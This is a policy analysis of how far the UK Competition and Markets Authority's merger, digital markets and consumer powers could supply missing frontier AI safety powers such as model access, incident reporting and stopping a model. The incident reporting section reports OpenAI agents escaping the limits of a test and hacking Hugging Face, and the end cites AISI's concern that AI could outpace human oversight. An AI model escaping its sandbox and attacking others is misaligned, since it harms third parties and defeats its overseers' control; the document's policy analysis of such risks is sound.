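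A later case is closer to what a safety-minded CMA might try. In 1975 the Home Office raised the price of a television licence, and thousands of people renewed early to avoid the increase. The Home Office told them to pay the difference or lose their licences. In *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office*, the Court of Appeal held that this was an abuse of the power to revoke a licence, because the minister was using it to collect money that Parliament had given him no power to demand. The CMA has no power to make an AI developer let AISI test its models, so by the same reasoning it could not get that access by threatening the developer with a competition investigation.

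The rule does allow a lawful measure to have useful side effects. In 1905 the House of Lords considered a case about Westminster's council, which had the power to build public lavatories but not subways. The council had built lavatories under a busy street with an entrance on each side, so people could also use them to cross. The Lords found this lawful because the council had genuinely wanted the lavatories. Similarly, the CMA could impose a requirement that genuinely served competition and welcome its safety benefits. If competition were only a pretext, the developer could ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to cancel the requirement.

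This strictness has a democratic justification. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which AI risks society should accept. The first gap the Committee lists is that Britain has not defined those risks. The CMA's statutes do not define them either, so if the CMA set a safety threshold for frontier models, it would have to choose the acceptable level of risk itself.

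### What the CMA says about its remit

The CMA has consistently treated AI safety in the broad sense as the responsibility of other bodies. In May 2023 it began a review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products such as chatbots. *AI Foundation Models* (2023) excludes from the review artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) and wider questions of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The CMA thought other authorities or the government were better placed to deal with these. It did plan to examine whether market incentives were producing "accurate and safe foundation models", but only in relation to businesses' duties under consumer law.

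The CMA gave its reasons later in 2023, in *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to government's White Paper, 'AI regulation'*. It said the harms it prevents are "not the type of harms commonly thought of when people think of safety". They are mainly slow economic harms, such as higher costs and less innovation, and breaches of consumers' rights. The CMA contrasted its own "narrow lenses" with the broader approach of the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the government's product safety regulator.

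The first full report on foundation models followed that September. According to the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the review did not cover security, among other important questions. Burness Paull's *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models* lists safety among the issues the CMA left to other regulators and the government.

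Ministers then asked the CMA to explain how it was managing AI risks. Their letter, from DSIT and DBT (the departments then responsible for technology and business), mentioned cybersecurity and misuse by "bad actors", but only "as relevant to their sector and remit". In its strategic update of April 2024, the CMA (2024) described its remit as competition and consumer protection, and named safety among the "parallel issues" on which it needed to work with others. It also warned that burdensome AI rules could shut out small firms, and wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. The CMA's mandate therefore gives it reason to urge caution about some proposals for safety regulation.

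The CMA's statements in 2026 have dealt more directly with safety, because companies have begun to sell AI agents that act for ordinary people. In March it published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It also works on agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which it shares with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. In October the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what its members expect from firms that sell these agents.

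Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November. That day the CMA (2026) stated that suppliers must design their products around "the safety, security and interests of their customers". This statement goes further than those of 2023 and 2024, but it rests on consumer law and concerns the people who use the agent. The CMA expects suppliers to explain an agent's risks, give customers easy control over it, and offer fair terms. A supplier could do all this and still sell an agent that a criminal could use against someone else.

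Consumer law gives the CMA real power over such products. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. But this law mainly protects individuals who buy for themselves, so it offers much less to the companies and public bodies that buy frontier models for their work.

The CMA's descriptions of its remit do not change what its statutes allow, and it could later take a broader view. It would then have to explain the change, and a developer that challenged it would quote the CMA's earlier statements.

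### Safety as part of quality

The best argument that competition law already covers AI safety has four steps:

1. Competition law protects the quality of products as well as their price.
2. Safety is part of the quality of an AI model.
3. A firm that faces little competition can let quality fall without losing many customers.
4. If weak competition has made a model less safe, the CMA can therefore treat the lost safety as a harm to competition.

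The first step in arguing that the CMA can act on safety is to show that it can act on quality, and that is settled. The Enterprise Act lists lower quality among the harms to customers that the CMA may remedy after a market investigation. In 2013 the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, blocked a merger between hospital trusts in Bournemouth and Poole. The National Health Service paid the trusts fixed prices for most treatments, so the Commission's main concern was that patients would have less choice and get worse care as a result.

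The second step also has good legal support. When a consumer pays for digital content, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires it to be of satisfactory quality and lists safety as one aspect of quality. Business customers also care about safety. A bank, for example, would pay more for an AI agent that is less likely to leak its records.

The CMA's own statements support the third step. In its response to the white paper, the CMA argued that when markets work well, firms have the right incentives to choose an appropriate level of security and testing, because customers can go elsewhere if a product falls short. This implies that the incentives weaken when customers cannot leave. In its strategic update, the CMA also warned that a few powerful firms could harm people by reducing the choice and quality of AI products.

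Suppose a company dominates office software and adds an AI agent that sometimes deletes customers' files. Its customers would like to leave, but moving years of documents to a rival would cost too much, so the company has little reason to fix the fault. All four steps of the argument hold here. The CMA could treat the unreliable agent as a result of weak competition, and would naturally respond by making switching easier. The argument is harder to apply to the dangers that the frontier AI bill was meant to address.

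The most serious problem is that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the model, a kind of harm economists call an externality. For instance, a safeguard against cyberattacks might cost a developer £10 million a year and prevent expected losses of £2 million to its customers and £50 million to everyone else. Society would gain from the safeguard, but the customers would pay at most £2 million for it, so the developer would leave it out however many rivals it had. Stronger competition would therefore not solve the problem.

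If the same safeguard prevented £15 million of losses to customers, they would be willing to pay its full cost. Developers competing for those customers would probably provide it, but a dominant developer might not. The quality argument therefore works for safety that protects customers. Some customers, such as banks and governments, could also be victims of an attack, but each would count only its own share of the damage. Making developers pay for harm to outsiders would give them a reason to prevent it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability as another gap in British law, and the CMA has no power to fill it.

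A second difficulty is that customers often cannot tell how safe a model is. They may notice frequent mistakes, but not a tendency to misbehave in rare circumstances. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show what can happen in such a market. Buyers who cannot recognise a good car will offer only the price of an average one, so owners of good cars stop selling. A careful AI developer faces a similar problem if customers will not pay extra for testing they cannot judge, and having more rivals would not solve it.

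The CMA has more scope here, because a lack of information can prevent a market from working well. In its response to the white paper, the CMA accepted that consumers may be unable to assess the security of an AI product, and that it may then need to step in. Its market investigation of funerals, which ended in 2020, found a comparable problem, as grieving families could not see how funeral directors cared for bodies behind the scenes. The CMA ordered the firms to publish their prices and recommended that the government set up a system to inspect the quality of care. If it found the same problem with AI models, it might well recommend the sort of safety law that Britain lacks.

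The CMA would also have to prove the cause of any shortfall in safety, by tracing it to a merger or to a feature of the market that harms competition. If developers with captive customers tested their models less than those that could easily lose business, the CMA would have useful evidence that weak competition was the cause. But if small developers tested less than Google, that would suggest that money and staff matter more than competition. Weak competition would also not be the cause if developers were cutting corners because they feared their rivals.

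A conduct requirement avoids part of this burden. Once the CMA has designated a firm, it does not have to prove that the firm's market power made its models less safe, only that the requirement serves one of the three objectives and is proportionate. Treating safety as part of product quality is therefore a workable basis for protecting customers who are stuck with a poor product. But it gives the CMA very little authority over biological weapons or loss of control, where most of the victims would not be the firm's customers.

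### A duty to publish safety evaluations

The trust and transparency objective may offer a better route. Suppose the CMA had designated a company for its consumer chatbot and wanted it to publish a safety evaluation of each new model. A rule requiring this would fit the objective, because users would learn more about the service, and it would also fit the permitted type of rule that covers clear and accurate information. The CMA suggested in 2023 that its remedies could make firms carry out and publish "algorithmic risk assessments". Its 2024 strategic update includes the principle that consumers and businesses should have the right information about the risks and limitations of foundation models.

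The rule's lawfulness would depend on what the evaluation measured. A user deciding whether to connect a chatbot to their email needs to know how often it leaks private information or ignores instructions. It is harder to argue that the same user needs to know whether the chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. A company choosing a supplier might want that information to protect its reputation, which gives the CMA a weak argument. The word "trust" in the objective's name does little to help the CMA's case, since the Act defines the objective entirely in terms of information that users need. The externality problem therefore remains, in a milder form.

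Customers' inability to judge safety would support the rule, because publication directly addresses that problem. But the information must be "accessible" as well as accurate, and few people can interpret a technical evaluation, so the CMA might also need to require a plain summary. Even then, the duty would put no pressure on the developer if users understood the results but chose the most capable chatbot regardless of its safety record.

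It is less clear that the CMA could make a company run evaluations it had not planned. If companies only had to publish existing results, they would have a reason to test less. The CMA could argue that users cannot make informed decisions about risks that nobody has measured. The company would reply that a duty to inform users does not require it to do new research. The Act does not settle the point, and the outcome might depend on how much the tests would cost.

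Such a rule would give the CMA its best legal reason to order a test of a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that published inaccurate safety information would be in breach, and the CMA can require a demonstration to check compliance, so the test would serve a purpose that Parliament gave the CMA. However, the test could cover only what the company had to tell its users, and it would come too late for dangers that arise while the company is still using the model internally.

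Publishing detailed results could also show criminals which safeguards are weakest. The CMA recognised that some information should not be public, for example if people could use it to manipulate a system, and argued that firms should then be fully open with regulators. A confidential report to AISI would be the sensible way to handle the most dangerous findings, which a safety regulator would most want to see. But users would learn nothing from it, so the CMA would struggle to justify it under the trust and transparency objective, which exists to inform them.

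### How ministers can bring in other interests

Ministers can influence the CMA's priorities by issuing a "strategic steer". The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) asks it to use the digital markets regime to "unlock opportunities for growth". Ministers could use a future steer to ask the CMA to prioritise AI cases in which competition and safety overlap, but they could not use it to add safety to the purposes in the Act. The CMA drew the same distinction about growth in its 2026 evidence to MPs, published by UK Parliament, which says that it has made growth a priority but that its "fundamental purpose is unchanged".

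In merger cases, ministers can go further and take the final decision themselves if the deal raises one of the public interest grounds in section 58 of the Enterprise Act. The grounds cover these interests:

- accurate news and free expression of opinion in the news media
- a sufficient range of views in the news media and of owners across the media
- high-quality broadcasting, and owners who are committed to broadcasting standards
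- the stability of the UK's financial system
- the UK's ability to combat public health emergencies and limit their effects

AI safety is not one of the public interest grounds on which ministers can intervene in a merger, although they can add a ground with Parliament's approval. The health ground concerns Britain's ability to respond to an emergency, which could suffer if a foreign company bought a vaccine manufacturer. A merger between two AI developers would not normally reduce that ability, even if one of their models could help someone create a dangerous virus.

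When ministers intervene in a merger, they must accept the findings of the CMA's report on competition, but they weigh those findings against the public interest. They can block a deal that does not harm competition, or allow one that does. In 2008 ministers let Lloyds TSB buy the failing bank HBOS to protect financial stability, even though the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, had warned that the merger could reduce competition.

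National security used to be one of these grounds, but Parliament moved it into a separate system under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which ministers run without needing the CMA. They can examine deals that give someone control of, or material influence over, a company, as well as purchases of assets such as computer code. AI is one of the sensitive fields in which a buyer must usually notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company. Ministers can block a deal or attach conditions. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

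This Act is better suited to frontier AI than the public interest grounds, because an AI model that can carry out cyberattacks is clearly a matter of national security. If a foreign company tried to buy a British AI laboratory, ministers could make strict protection of the laboratory's models a condition of the sale. They can also direct how the CMA handles the merger if national security requires it.

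However, the Act lets ministers intervene only on a risk that arises from an acquisition. They have nothing to review if a company trains a dangerous model with its own money and sells neither shares nor technology. The Act also does not cover acquisitions completed before 12 November 2020, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014.

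## What has the CMA done about frontier AI developers so far?

The CMA began studying the companies behind frontier models in 2023, before the digital markets regime existed. Since then it has reviewed the market for foundation models, examined five partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers, and given Google and Apple strategic market status (SMS). Its November 2026 statement on Meta's Muse agent is based on its separate consumer law powers.

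### The foundation models review

The CMA launched its review in May 2023 and published a first report that September and an update in April 2024. It said it launched the review partly because the government had asked regulators in its white paper to consider five principles, including safety. The CMA studied how the market might develop, what this could mean for competition and consumers, and which principles should guide that development. It wasn't investigating any particular company, so the review could not end in an order or a fine.

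The April 2024 update identified three risks to competition:

- Firms that control the inputs needed to build models, such as computing power, data and expert staff, could restrict access to them to protect themselves from rivals.
- Firms that are already powerful in consumer or business markets could use that position to steer customers towards their own AI services.
- Partnerships between the leading firms could strengthen the market power they already have.

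To illustrate the last risk, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. All three risks concern who can build and sell AI models, so a developer with a dangerous model and many competitors would not raise any of them.

The update also settled on six principles, one fewer than the first report because the CMA merged flexibility into choice:

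- **Access.** Developers can continue to get the inputs they need.
- **Diversity.** Customers have a range of models and types of model available.
- **Choice.** Businesses and consumers can decide how to use models, and can switch between them.
- **Fair dealing.** Firms do not behave anti-competitively.
- **Transparency.** Businesses and consumers have the right information about the risks and limitations of models.
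- **Accountability.** Developers, and the firms that build products on their models, answer for what the models produce.

A safety regulator would ask for more than the CMA's principles of transparency and accountability. Suppose a developer finds, before release, that its new model can break into poorly defended company networks. It could satisfy the transparency principle by warning its customers, and the accountability principle by accepting responsibility for the model's outputs. A safety regulator would also check things that the CMA's principles leave to the developer. It would want to see the test results, and to know who in the company can stop the release and how bad a result would have to be before they did so. It would also ask how well the company protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model without any safeguards.

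The principles are also voluntary, and there is no public sign that any developer changed how it trains or tests models because of them. They mainly affected the CMA's own work, since the CMA promised in the update to scrutinise partnerships more closely under merger law. It still monitors AI markets for their effects on "consumers, competition, investment, productivity and growth".

### Five partnerships under merger law

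Between December 2023 and March 2025 the CMA looked at five deals in which Microsoft, Amazon or Google had invested in an AI developer, supplied it with computing power or hired its staff. It closed all five without imposing any conditions.

| Deal | Date of decision | Outcome | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | 17 May 2024 | Not a merger the CMA could review | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
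| Microsoft and Inflection AI | 4 September 2024 | Cleared in the first phase | It was a merger, but with no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not a merger the CMA could review | Anthropic's UK turnover and the firms' share of supply were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Not a merger the CMA could review | Google had not gained material influence |
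| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Not a merger the CMA could review | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and had not moved up to control |

The OpenAI inquiry took the longest, at almost 15 months. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied most of its computing power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, after Microsoft had offered jobs to him and his staff. The CMA asked the public for comments a few weeks later. It decided that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but did not control it, partly because by early 2025 OpenAI depended less on Microsoft for computing power. Joel Bamford, who ran the CMA's merger work, warned that the decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

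Microsoft's influence over OpenAI also mattered for safety. The board that dismissed Altman governed a non-profit and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. If an investor can overrule such a board, the board is a weak check on risky decisions. The CMA had good reason to examine Microsoft's influence, because merger law depends on whether one company controls another. But if it had found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would next have asked whether this had reduced competition for British customers, and would have had no reason to ask whether the board could still restrain the company.

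The Inflection decision extended the CMA's reach the most. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and nearly all of its staff, and paid to license its technology, but bought no shares. The CMA ruled that a team and its know-how could amount to a business under the Enterprise Act, so Microsoft had in effect acquired one. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. A large company therefore cannot avoid British merger control simply by hiring a lab's staff instead of buying its shares.

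The Anthropic cases failed for different reasons. Amazon had committed $4 billion, but Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force, and the two companies' share of supply did not reach 25 per cent. Google had invested more than $2 billion and supplied cloud computing. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, with no votes or board seats, according to court filings that the New York Times reported in March 2025. Microsoft owned less than 1 per cent of Mistral.

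Minority stakes can still fall under merger control despite these outcomes. In four of the five cases the CMA never reached the question of harm to competition, and the obstacles it met may not arise in the next deal. Anthropic has grown a great deal since 2024, so its UK turnover could now exceed the current threshold of £100 million. Under the 33 per cent test in the 2024 Act, Anthropic would need only some link to the UK, whatever its turnover. Amazon might have a large enough share to meet that test, since the CMA has put the company's share of British cloud services at between 30 and 40 per cent. A new investment would still have to give Amazon material influence over Anthropic, or more influence than before.

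The OpenAI decision makes a further review of Microsoft's partnership with the company harder, although it never tested whether the partnership harmed competition. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27 per cent of the new company. The CMA would normally presume that a stake of that size gives material influence, but it had already found that Microsoft had such influence. It could therefore open a new merger case only if Microsoft had gone from material influence to control. No later merger case at the CMA appears to concern a stake in a frontier developer.

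The inquiries mainly required developers to answer questions and wait. They may have contributed to Microsoft's decision in July 2024 to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it made while authorities in Britain, the EU and the United States were examining the partnership. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made good progress. None of the five decisions changed what a developer had to do before it trained or released a model.

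### Google search, with and without Gemini

The CMA made its first SMS designation on 10 October 2025, for Google's general search service and the advertising it sells there. Google handles more than 90 per cent of general searches in the UK. Bing, its largest traditional rival, handles less than 5 per cent. A firm can be designated only if its market power is entrenched, so the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) had to decide whether AI would soon weaken Google's position. ChatGPT alone received between one and two billion queries from the UK in June 2025.

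People ask ChatGPT to do many things that a search engine can't, such as drafting a letter. The CMA therefore counted the queries for which an AI assistant uses a search engine before answering, since these compete most directly with Google. These were few compared with Google searches. Google could also defend its position by relying on agreements that make it hard for rivals to reach users, using data from Android and Chrome, and adding AI to its search pages. The CMA concluded that Google's power would last despite AI, and that AI assistants face many of the same barriers as rival search engines.

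The CMA's designation of Google in general search covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places among its search results, and AI Mode, a tab in which a model answers the query directly. The CMA defined general search as a service that searches the web, and can draw on other sources, to return information on any subject. It included both products because it treats everything Google Search returns as part of search, whatever technology produces it, and Google agreed with this.

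The CMA left out the Gemini assistant, which people use separately from Google Search, because of how Google offered it and how people used it at the time. It found that Gemini uses search results as only one of many inputs for its responses. Some people use Gemini like a search engine, but the evidence was mixed, and the CMA described the market for AI assistants as relatively small, new and fast-changing.

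AI Mode runs on a Gemini model, so the same technology can be inside the regime in one product and outside it in another. The CMA drew a similar line for the search boxes that Google supplies to other websites. They count as general search if the website's owner sets them to search the whole web, but not if they search only that website. Classifying by product makes sense for a competition authority, which is concerned with the service customers get. A safety regulator would have little reason to do the same, because a model that could help someone attack a computer network has that ability in whichever product Google puts it.

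The CMA has excluded Gemini from the designation, but could add it after a public consultation if people come to use it more for search. The designation would then cover Gemini only as a search engine, so it could apply when someone asks which boiler to buy but not when they ask it to write software. The CMA also noted that, even while Gemini is outside the designation, the search rules might apply if Google used its position in search to favour Gemini, as they might with Google News, a separate news service.

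### The June 2026 requirements

The CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services* (2025) shows that rules followed the designation slowly. The CMA consulted on a package of proposed rules in January 2026, met affected businesses in February, and in June imposed three conduct requirements, on publishers, fair ranking and data portability. The January package had also included choice screens, which ask people to pick a search provider.

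The publisher requirement responds to a complaint from newspapers and other websites that they need to appear in Google's results, but fewer people click through to their articles when an AI Overview uses them to answer the question. As proposed in January, the rule would let publishers stop Google from using their pages in AI Overviews or to train AI models outside search, while keeping those pages in search results. It would also require Google to credit its sources properly in AI answers.

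Under the fair ranking proposal, Google would have to show that it ranks businesses fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and give them an effective way to complain. The data portability proposal would legally require Google to keep offering an existing service that lets people move their search history to another company. A smaller developer's AI assistant could use that history to give new customers more personal answers from the first day, which would help the developer compete with Google.

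The publisher requirement is the only CMA measure so far that affects the training of AI models, and it concerns whose text Google may use. If many publishers refused, a future Gemini model might know less about recent events, but it would be no less able to write malicious software, since it would have learned that skill mostly from other material. Crediting sources has a clearer safety benefit, because someone who gets a doubtful answer about a medicine can check its source, but this benefit is limited to ordinary mistakes in search results.

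Of the three rules, the fair ranking rule comes closest to requiring Google to test its models. Google may have to run many queries to show that its AI answers treat businesses fairly. But it would be checking for bias against businesses such as hotels and shops, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways. None of the three rules requires Google to show that a model is safe before it goes on sale, or to tell anyone when a model behaves dangerously.

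### Apple, Google and the phone

Later in October 2025 the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, which include their operating systems, app stores and browsers. These designations affect AI developers as customers. OpenAI and Anthropic reach many of their users through phone apps, which Apple or Google must approve before listing them in their stores. In February 2026 Apple and Google offered the CMA commitments to review and rank apps fairly.

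App store review is a private form of approval before release that can catch apps that are malicious or misuse personal data. The CMA wants Apple and Google to review apps without favouring their own products. But the review covers the app, while the model usually runs in the developer's data centre, so the developer can replace the model without submitting the app for approval again.

### Microsoft and Copilot

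The Microsoft case is the first to have workplace AI among its main concerns. The CMA's *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* opened it on 14 May 2026. It covers five kinds of software that Microsoft sells to organisations:

- office software such as Word, Excel and Teams
- Windows for personal computers
- Windows for servers
- databases
- security software

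The CMA thinks it may be able to treat all five as a single activity, because organisations use them together. Between 20 and 30 million people in British organisations used Microsoft's office software in its 2025 financial year. Customers find it hard to leave, since they would have to retrain staff and rebuild their security arrangements.

The CMA's notice included Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as part of the office software. This covered both the Copilot features inside programs such as Outlook and Excel and the assistant in the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The CMA left open how far AI belonged in the other four activities. It described each activity by its function, so a new product that does the same job would also be covered, whatever Microsoft called it.

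On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft and listed areas where rules might follow, including AI features in office software (*Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026). Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA will look at whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. A company that already gets an assistant with its office software has less reason to pay for another. In June, an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) had pointed out that many Microsoft licences come with free access to Copilot Chat, and it supported the CMA's lines of inquiry.

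Microsoft opposes the designation. It told the CMA that the proposed scope was too broad and that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). It also argues that Copilot already works alongside competing services. Google, which sells rival office software and was the first company designated, supports the proposal. Much of their dispute is about what Microsoft charges customers who run its software on other companies' clouds, which has little to do with AI models.

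Copilot also shows that the company selling an AI product may not be the one that built its model. Kahn (2026) reported that in March 2026 Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks based on Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Anthropic therefore supplies part of a product that the CMA may soon regulate, and sells a competing product of its own. A rule that opened Microsoft's software to other assistants could bring Anthropic more customers, but it would place no duty on Anthropic and would not change how Claude is trained or tested.

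Two parts of the case do touch on security in a broad sense. First, it covers security software, such as Defender, which looks for attacks. The CMA is concerned that customers may struggle to use a rival's product with the rest of Microsoft's software. If they could switch more easily, some would probably get better protection against attackers who use AI. Second, the CMA argues, in a passage Ingham quotes, that not depending on a single provider is "increasingly important for resilience and strategic autonomy". If every government office used the same assistant, a single fault could disrupt them all. Having several suppliers would limit that damage, provided their assistants did not all run on the same model.

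The CMA's consultation on its *Proposed decision* (2026) closed in November, and it published the responses on 2 December. It must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to designate Microsoft, although it can extend that deadline by up to three months for special reasons. The CMA imposed its first search requirements on Google about eight months after designating it. At the same pace, Microsoft's first requirements would come in autumn 2027, about 17 months after the investigation began.

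### Frontier models remain outside

The CMA has never given a company strategic market status (SMS) for developing frontier models. In May 2026, it said its investigation into Microsoft was the fourth SMS investigation it had opened since the regime began in January 2025. The other three covered Google search and the two mobile platforms, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*. OpenAI and Anthropic have come before the CMA only as the smaller partner in a merger inquiry. Google DeepMind belongs to a group that the CMA has designated twice, but neither designation covers training new models.

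The CMA also passed over a case that would have brought it closer to that work. In July 2025 its cloud market investigation recommended that it consider designating Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest providers, as having SMS. Developers train their models in data centres like theirs. On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to prioritise those investigations and announced the one into business software. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) calls this a surprise and asks whether the CMA is making too little use of its new powers.

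A cloud designation would have covered prices, contracts and how easily customers can switch, so it would not have let the CMA control what developers train. But it might have given the CMA a reason to ask cloud companies who rents their largest clusters of chips, and on what terms. A safety regulator would want much the same information, because a very large order for computing power is one of the few outward signs that a company is about to train a more powerful model.

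## Which of the missing safety powers could the CMA supply?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, which make a useful checklist for the CMA. The MPs thought five approaches might be needed together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. They also asked the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

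Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response is due in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a partial answer within a fortnight of the committee's report, when he set out his four principles to MPs. In the exchange, which Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham said that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the labs. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the report. The principles don't cover liability or whistleblowers, and Burnham offered them only as the start of an international conversation.

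### Access, verification and evidence before release

Three of the gaps concern what outsiders can find out about a model. Britain has no statutory power to obtain access to a model, and it does not require developers to have their safety claims independently verified or to produce evidence of safety before release. The CMA comes closest to filling the first gap, because it can order a company to hand over information or carry out a test if the result is relevant to the CMA's digital markets work.

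That condition is less restrictive than it looks. If the CMA were considering whether to designate OpenAI for its chatbot, it would have to forecast OpenAI's market power for at least five years. A much better unreleased model would be good evidence that OpenAI would keep its lead, so the CMA could justify asking how well that model performs. In the Microsoft case, which includes security software, it could ask how well an AI product finds flaws in computer code. Attackers can use the same ability, so a test with a competition purpose could reveal a good deal about a dangerous capability.

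AISI would benefit only if the CMA could share the results, and Part 9 of the Enterprise Act restricts that. The CMA may pass on confidential business information for its own work or to help another body carry out certain statutory functions, but AISI has no statutory functions. The CMA could ask AISI's scientists to help design and interpret a test for a competition case, but the scientists could not freely reuse the results in their safety work unless the company agreed.

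The CMA would also see a model only when a competition case called for it, whereas AISI wants to test each new generation. Even then, the CMA would find it hard to justify some important tests, such as whether a determined user can get past a model's safeguards, because the results have little bearing on the developer's market power.

The CMA is somewhat better placed to provide independent verification. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An evaluator who needs the developer's cooperation may have to accept this. If the CMA appointed a skilled person (an outside expert it can make a firm pay for), the company could not remove passages before the CMA read the report. It could only ask the CMA to keep commercial secrets out of any published version.

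The CMA can also check some safety claims without designating any company. If a company tells consumers that nobody can trick its agent into revealing their passwords, and its own tests show otherwise, it is breaking consumer law by misleading them. The CMA can demand the test results and fine the company, however small it is. But consumer law applies only if the company made a claim to consumers or hid something they needed to know before buying, so it would rarely cover a technical report to governments about biological weapons.

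The CMA cannot require a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. It can review a merger before it completes, but it does not approve products, and its consumer powers apply only once a company promotes or sells a product. Constantin reports that Reynolds thinks a legal duty to test before release would be counter-productive, so ministers are unlikely to welcome an attempt by the CMA to impose one indirectly.

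### Incident reporting

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan in September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Byrne's committee concluded in November that Britain lacked mandatory incident reporting.

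The CMA could send OpenAI an information notice about an incident like this one, provided the answer was relevant to a digital markets case. But it would first have to hear about the incident, and a reporting duty is most valuable for incidents nobody outside the company has noticed.

A designated firm would have to tell the CMA somewhat more. The CMA can require regular reports on how the firm is complying with its conduct requirements, and if one of those requirements covered complaints, the reports could include users' accounts of dangerous behaviour. The July incident would probably not have appeared in them, because Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a ChatGPT user making a complaint. The reports might also arrive months late, whereas the cyber bill would require the organisations it covers to send a first notice within 24 hours.

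### Stopping a model

The MPs also found that nobody has the power to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. Members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch", according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The objection in the title is that British firms would still rely too heavily on foreign technology. That reliance would also make a kill switch harder to use, since ministers would hesitate to shut down a model that thousands of businesses depended on.

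The CMA's closest equivalent to the missing safety powers is its power to impose interim measures during a Competition Act investigation. In urgent cases, section 35 allows it to give whatever directions it considers appropriate to prevent significant damage or protect "the public interest", which the Act does not define.

Suppose the CMA suspected a dominant software company of abusing its position by forcing an AI agent on customers who wanted only a word processor, and criminals then learned to hijack the agent. The CMA could use section 35 to order the company to stop supplying the two together during the investigation, and it could cite the attacks as a reason for urgency. The order might remove the agent from millions of computers. However, the CMA could make it only because the agent reached those customers through the suspected abuse. If customers had freely chosen the same agent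 from several on offer, they would be in just as much danger, but the CMA could not use section 35 to help them.

Competition authorities have seldom used this power. In February 2006 the Office of Fair Trading stopped the London Metal Exchange from extending the hours of its electronic trading platform after a smaller rival complained. It withdrew the order that May. The case shows that an interim order can delay a change to a product, but also that it is hard to judge a market quickly. The CMA must also tell the company what it proposes and let the company respond, which takes time in an emergency.

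Consumer law offers a more direct route. The CMA can ask a court to make a company restrict or disable a website or app, temporarily if necessary, when the company has broken consumer law and nothing else would fully stop the breach. The court must be satisfied that the order is needed to avoid a risk of serious harm to consumers as a group. A consumer agent that emptied its users' bank accounts might well meet this test, whatever the size of its developer. An agent that worked as its users wanted but helped some of them attack other people probably would not, because the developer would have broken no duty to its customers.

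Any British order to stop a model would have limited effect abroad. It could cut off customers in Britain, but an attacker in another country could still use the model against a British hospital. A new safety regulator would face the same difficulty, which is one reason for the convention the committee wants.

### Risk thresholds, internal use and open release

The CMA can do almost nothing about three of the gaps. One is the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, which the committee thinks the government should provide. Until someone defines it, a regulator with every other power on the list would still have to guess when to use them.

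The UK also lacks controls on what companies do with models they have not released. Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from AISI, which said companies now use AI to build their next models and there is evidence that this speeds up development. AISI believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The most worrying model may therefore be one that only its developer's staff can use.

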